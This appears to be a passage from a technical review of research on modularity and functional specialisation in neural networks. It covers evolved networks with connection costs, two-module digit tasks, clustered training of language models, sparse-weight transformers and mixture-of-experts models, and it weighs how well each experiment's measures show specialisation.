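Attempts to reproduce the effect have had mixed results. The AI Safety Camp group tried many mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents, but its networks were non-modular whether or not the goals changed. The group called this a mostly failed replication, because it had simplified the original selection procedure and had not tried a second experiment with logic circuits. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* (2015) also found no increase in modularity when simulated gene networks had to meet alternating targets, even when only half of the relevant genes had a changing target. Clune, Mouret and Lipson did get modular networks from changing goals on the retina task in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), when the goals changed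 fast enough.

The AI Safety Camp group suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals may favour a non-modular network that handles that particular switch well, and that a modular network would have an advantage only when the next goal is unfamiliar. The group proposed testing this by drawing each goal at random from a large set of goals that share the same sub-problems, without repeating any. It also acknowledged that its simulation might not have been able to find modular solutions at all.

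### The cost of connections

Clune and colleagues mainly wanted to test a different cause of modularity. Connections in a brain take up space and use energy, so evolution may favour networks with fewer and shorter ones, and modularity could be a by-product. They evolved networks on the fixed "left and right" goal for 25,000 generations. In 50 trials they selected only for performance, and in another 50 they also selected for a low sum of squared connection lengths, which affected selection only a quarter of the time.

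| | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Structural modularity (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Trials with left and right inputs in different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Trials with one node that solves the left side and another that solves the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

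The last two rows come from further trials, which began with networks that had already solved one of the goals perfectly.

Clune and colleagues also searched for the best-performing network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, including high cost with low modularity, so selecting for performance alone did not favour modular networks. Among perfect networks below a certain cost, those with lower costs were more modular. Modular networks also evolved when the cost was the number of connections, and when the researchers kept the original cost but scrambled the positions of the inputs.

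In these experiments, structure and function often matched, but not always. In 44% of the trials with a connection cost, the most modular division of the network did not put the left and right inputs in different groups. The connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate sub-problems, which was to decide whether any four pixels were on. This task requires all eight inputs, so the groups in the network's wiring can't correspond to independent parts of the task. The increase was smaller than on the divisible task, but it shows that a connection cost can produce structural modules by itself.

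### Two modules with an adjustable link

Béna and Goodman avoided having to search for modules by building networks from two recurrent modules. They chose what fraction p of the possible connections between the modules to include, which also fixes Q. Each module receives an image of a different handwritten digit. The network has to report one of the digits if both are odd or both are even, and the other digit otherwise.

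In an ideal division of labour for this task, each module recognises its own digit and sends the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Nothing forces this division, however, and with enough connections each module can also learn what the other's digit is.

The researchers measured specialisation in three ways after training:

- Probing: they froze the network and trained a small classifier to identify each digit from one module's activations. A specialised module should reveal its own digit and little about the other.
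- Ablation: they trained one classifier on the activations of both modules, then masked one module and recorded how much worse the classifier became at identifying each digit.
- Correlation: they held one digit fixed, varied the other, and checked how similar a module's activations remained. A module specialised in the fixed digit should hardly change.

Each measure gives a score M for how strongly a module is linked to a digit. Béna and Goodman rescale it so that 0 is the level expected with no link and 1 is a perfect one:

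rescaled M = (M − b) / (1 − b),

where b is the baseline, 10% for guessing one of ten digits. A module's preference F is its rescaled score for the first digit minus its score for the second. The specialisation of the network is

|F₁ − F₂| / 2,

where F₁ and F₂ are the preferences of the two modules. Suppose a classifier can identify the first digit from module 1 with 91% accuracy and the second with 55%. The rescaled scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so F₁ is 0.4. If module 2 shows the reverse pattern, F₂ is −0.4 and the network scores 0.4. If both modules prefer the first digit equally, the network scores 0.

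With 25 neurons in each module, the networks were only weakly specialised even when Q was above 0.4, close to its maximum of 0.5 for two equal groups. All three measures rose sharply only as Q approached the maximum. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to p = 0.11, which still leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction, and these can carry far more than the one bit that the task requires.

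The published paper gives no exact point at which specialisation begins. *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) gives thresholds for an earlier set of networks with 100 neurons per module. On two measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q exceeded 0.49, meaning that fewer than 1% of the possible connections were present. A third measure was based on how many of the 5% of weights that could best identify a digit were in each module. It rose from the start, but not substantially until Q was about 0.4. These figures do not transfer directly to the 2025 results, because the modules were larger and two of the measures were different.

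The agreement between the three 2025 measures is reassuring, but they all test what can be learned about the digits from a module's activations. Even the ablation test uses a newly trained classifier in place of the network's own output. A module might therefore hold information about the other digit without using it, just as Saha and colleagues' networks hardly used the direction that best predicted motion. A stricter test would damage one module and check whether the original network begins to misread one digit while still reading the other correctly.

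### When the modules did specialise

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the resources and the architecture to find out what produces specialisation. The inputs have to be separable. Specialisation disappeared when the two digits tended to be the same, because a module could usually predict one digit from the other. It was stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and gave each module letters from a different set, probably because learning to read one set helps less with the other.

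Modules also specialise only when resources are scarce, but which resource matters depends on the design. If each module sees only its own digit, it can learn about the other digit only through the link, so the number of connections matters most. If both modules see both digits, limiting the link does much less, and specialisation appears mainly when each module has too few neurons to recognise both digits alone. Every block in an ordinary language model can read the same residual stream, so these models are more like the second design.

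Specialisation also depends on how the network produces its answer. In the main experiment, each module gave its own answer and the network used the more confident one. Often one module came to provide most of the network's answers, so it needed information about both digits. The other module supplied context, which is a kind of division of labour, but the measures don't count it because they only test whether the modules specialise in separate digits. Networks in which both modules fed a shared output specialised more.

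Specialisation also changed while a network was running. Béna and Goodman measured it at each time step and varied when the modules could communicate. With many connections, specialisation fell as soon as communication began and then stayed level, but with noisy images, which supply new information at every step, it kept falling. If only one digit had appeared so far, both modules began to specialise in it. An ablation that covers a whole run would average over these changes, so it could make two modules look partly specialised when they were fully specialised early on and not at all later.

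These networks were less accurate when their modules were more separate, with fewer connections between them. This is partly because fewer connections mean fewer adjustable weights.

### Training ordinary layers to form clusters

Béna and Goodman fixed which connections could exist. Golechha and colleagues instead let every connection exist and trained the network to make little use of those between clusters. They divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into k clusters, pair the clusters up, and measure

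C = sum of squared weights within clusters / sum of all squared weights.

If a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and each input has a weight of 3 to the output in its own cluster and 1 to the other, the squared weights within clusters sum to 18 out of a total of 20, so C is 0.9. With k equal clusters, a layer with no cluster structure scores about 1/k, because that share of the squared weights falls within clusters by chance.

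Spectral clustering initially found little structure. With two clusters, C was only about 0.6 on a network trained to classify CIFAR-10's colour photographs, where chance is 0.5. Grouping weights that changed together during training, rather than large weights, helped slightly. The language model Pythia-70M started near chance, but its C moved away from chance after two passes through the fine-tuning data.

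| Number of clusters | Chance | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

To achieve this, Golechha and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises to

L = prediction error − λC,

where λ sets how much clustering counts. The choice of clusters made no lasting difference. Spectral clustering gave a slightly better starting point, but its advantage disappeared during training, so the researchers simply cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons. Whatever natural groups the network had at the start, training could replace them with arbitrary ones.

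A C of 0.97 can overstate the separation, because squaring the weights means that small ones add very little to the total. With four equal clusters, a layer has three times as many weights between clusters as within them. If all the weights within clusters were one size and all those between clusters another, a C of 0.97 would mean that each weight between clusters was about a tenth as large as each weight within them. The weights between clusters would still make up nearly a quarter of the total by absolute value. Béna and Goodman's networks lost their specialisation with far fewer connections between parts, though those connections were not limited to small weights.

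### Smaller circuits without more specialisation

Golechha and colleagues tested whether each cluster was sufficient by running its network with only that cluster active, and whether it was necessary by switching off only that cluster. In the network trained on photographs, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising deer, and another for trucks. An earlier version of the paper, *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, concluded from such results that clusters specialise. But the deer and truck results come only from a clustered network, and arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network might also matter more for some classes than others, as random groups of neurons did in Hod and colleagues' experiments.

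Results for GPT-2 Small show how easily such a test can mislead. The researchers took the intact model's correct predictions, switched on one of four clusters at a time, and counted how many clusters failed to make each prediction alone. All four failed on about 30% of the predictions in an ordinary model and about 1% in the clustered model. The main text treats this count as the number of clusters a prediction needs, so a low count seems to show that only one or two clusters produce the prediction.

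An appendix gives a different explanation of the count. If only one of the four clusters fails to make a prediction on its own, each of the other three can make it alone. The clustered model had more predictions of this kind. Clusters that can replace one another are redundant, which is nearly the opposite of specialised. The training also clustered only the MLP matrices, so the attention heads may have produced many of these predictions with little help from any cluster.

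The later version, *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, withdrew the stronger claim. It concludes that clustered models form smaller circuits but are no more specialised by task than ordinary ones.

To measure circuit size, Golechha and colleagues repeatedly removed weights not needed to recognise a particular class. On the photographs, the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the clustered network's. Smaller circuits are easier to study, but part of the difference may follow directly from the training. With four clusters, three quarters of the weights in a layer run between clusters, and training has already pushed them towards zero. Removing them therefore has little effect on the network's output, whether or not the clusters do different things.

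A one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, gives a cleaner example of a network's structure changing while its function stays the same. Every part of the transformer became perfectly clustered, and it still solved the task completely. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled that of an ordinary network, which suggests that it had learned the same algorithm. Modular addition has no obvious independent sub-tasks that separate clusters could perform.

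### Short connections and sparse weights

Brain-inspired modular training applies a connection cost to networks that learn by gradient descent. Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark introduced it in 2023 in *Seeing is Believing*. They give every neuron a position in space and penalise each connection in proportion to its strength and length. Gradient descent can't move a neuron that starts in the wrong place, so the method swaps neurons from time to time when this shortens the wiring.

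On small tasks, such as computing two unrelated formulas at once, the resulting networks split into separate parts. The main evidence is that the modules are visible in a diagram of the wiring. When two parts share no connections, a diagram is nearly as good as an ablation, since damage to one part cannot reach the other. The diagram is much weaker evidence when some connections remain. Béna and Goodman note that this method and a similar one both needed more than a penalty on connections to produce modules. The penalty also competes with accuracy, so researchers have to choose how much performance to give up for tidier wiring.

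In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which almost all weights are exactly zero. This limits each neuron to a few connections, but the training does not assign connections to groups. The researchers pruned the models to find circuits for simple tasks in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In ablation tests, a circuit could perform its task with the rest of the model fixed at average activations, and removing the circuit made the model much worse at the task.

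The circuits in sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models of the same general ability. However, making a model of fixed size sparser reduces its ability, and sparse models take far more computation to train than ordinary models of similar ability. Sparsity makes each circuit easier to read, but these tests measure whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a task, not whether it is specific to that task.

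### Assigning functions to experts

A more direct approach is to assign each part a function. *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, by Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (ICLR 2026), divides the layers of a pretrained language model into four experts, modelled on the human brain networks for language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. A router sends each token to an expert. Training begins with a small set of examples that match each expert to its domain, then continues with ordinary data without such labels.

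The experts remain specialised after this later training. Ablating one substantially lowers scores on benchmarks that depend on its domain. The models also match or outperform comparable ones without specialised experts, so separation does not have to reduce performance.

As in any mixture-of-experts model, ablation alone would not establish what the experts do. AlKhamissi and colleagues also steered the model by sending tokens to a different expert, for instance to favour social over logical reasoning. The resulting change in behaviour is better evidence than ablation that the experts have learned different things. But the researchers chose the four functions, so the result shows that a language model can keep this division without showing whether it would develop the division on its own.

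Most mixture-of-experts models learn during training how to divide work among their experts, and the experts do not always specialise in ways that people would recognise. "Mixtral of Experts", which describes an open model released in 2023, reports no obvious assignment of experts by topic, though some experts favoured particular kinds of syntax. "OLMoE: Open Mixture-of-Experts Language Models", from 2024, reports more specialisation by subject and vocabulary. Both findings concern which tokens each expert receives, so they are not yet evidence of separate functions.

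Other methods fall between these approaches. Golechha and colleagues point to gradient routing, in which researchers decide in advance which parts of a network will learn from which data, and to MONET, which trains many narrow experts without assigning them subjects. A stated benefit of gradient routing is that a user can later remove a particular ability. This claim is easy to test, since removing the assigned part should remove that ability and nothing else.

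### The pressure that aligns structure with function

Whether separate parts develop separate functions seems to depend on how much information they can exchange compared with how much the task requires. Béna and Goodman's task required only one bit, and nothing in the task kept modules with dozens of connections from exchanging more. Q does not take the task into account, so at the same Q, one pair of modules could be almost isolated while another has more capacity than it can use.

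Clustering a transformer's MLP matrices has little effect on function, perhaps because attention heads can still combine information from all the clusters and write it to the residual stream, where later clusters can use it. To isolate the clusters, researchers would have to restrict the attention heads and the residual stream as well. They could then gradually let more information pass between clusters, ablating each cluster at every step, to find when damage to one begins to impair the function of others.

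Limiting communication between modules is not enough to give them separate functions if the task has no separable parts or if each module can do everything alone. Modules with ample capacity can duplicate one another's work, as the clusters in GPT-2 Small may have done. If researchers assign functions during training, they don't need to limit communication or capacity, and they know what each module is meant to learn. But this works only for functions they can name and provide examples of.

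Functions can be separate without separate wiring. Han and colleagues found neurons specific to language and to formal reasoning in ordinary transformers, which were trained without a penalty on the connections between those neurons. Even well-separated modules may not bring every benefit that engineers expect. Béna and Goodman cite evidence that networks with specialised modules do not always recombine them to solve new problems.
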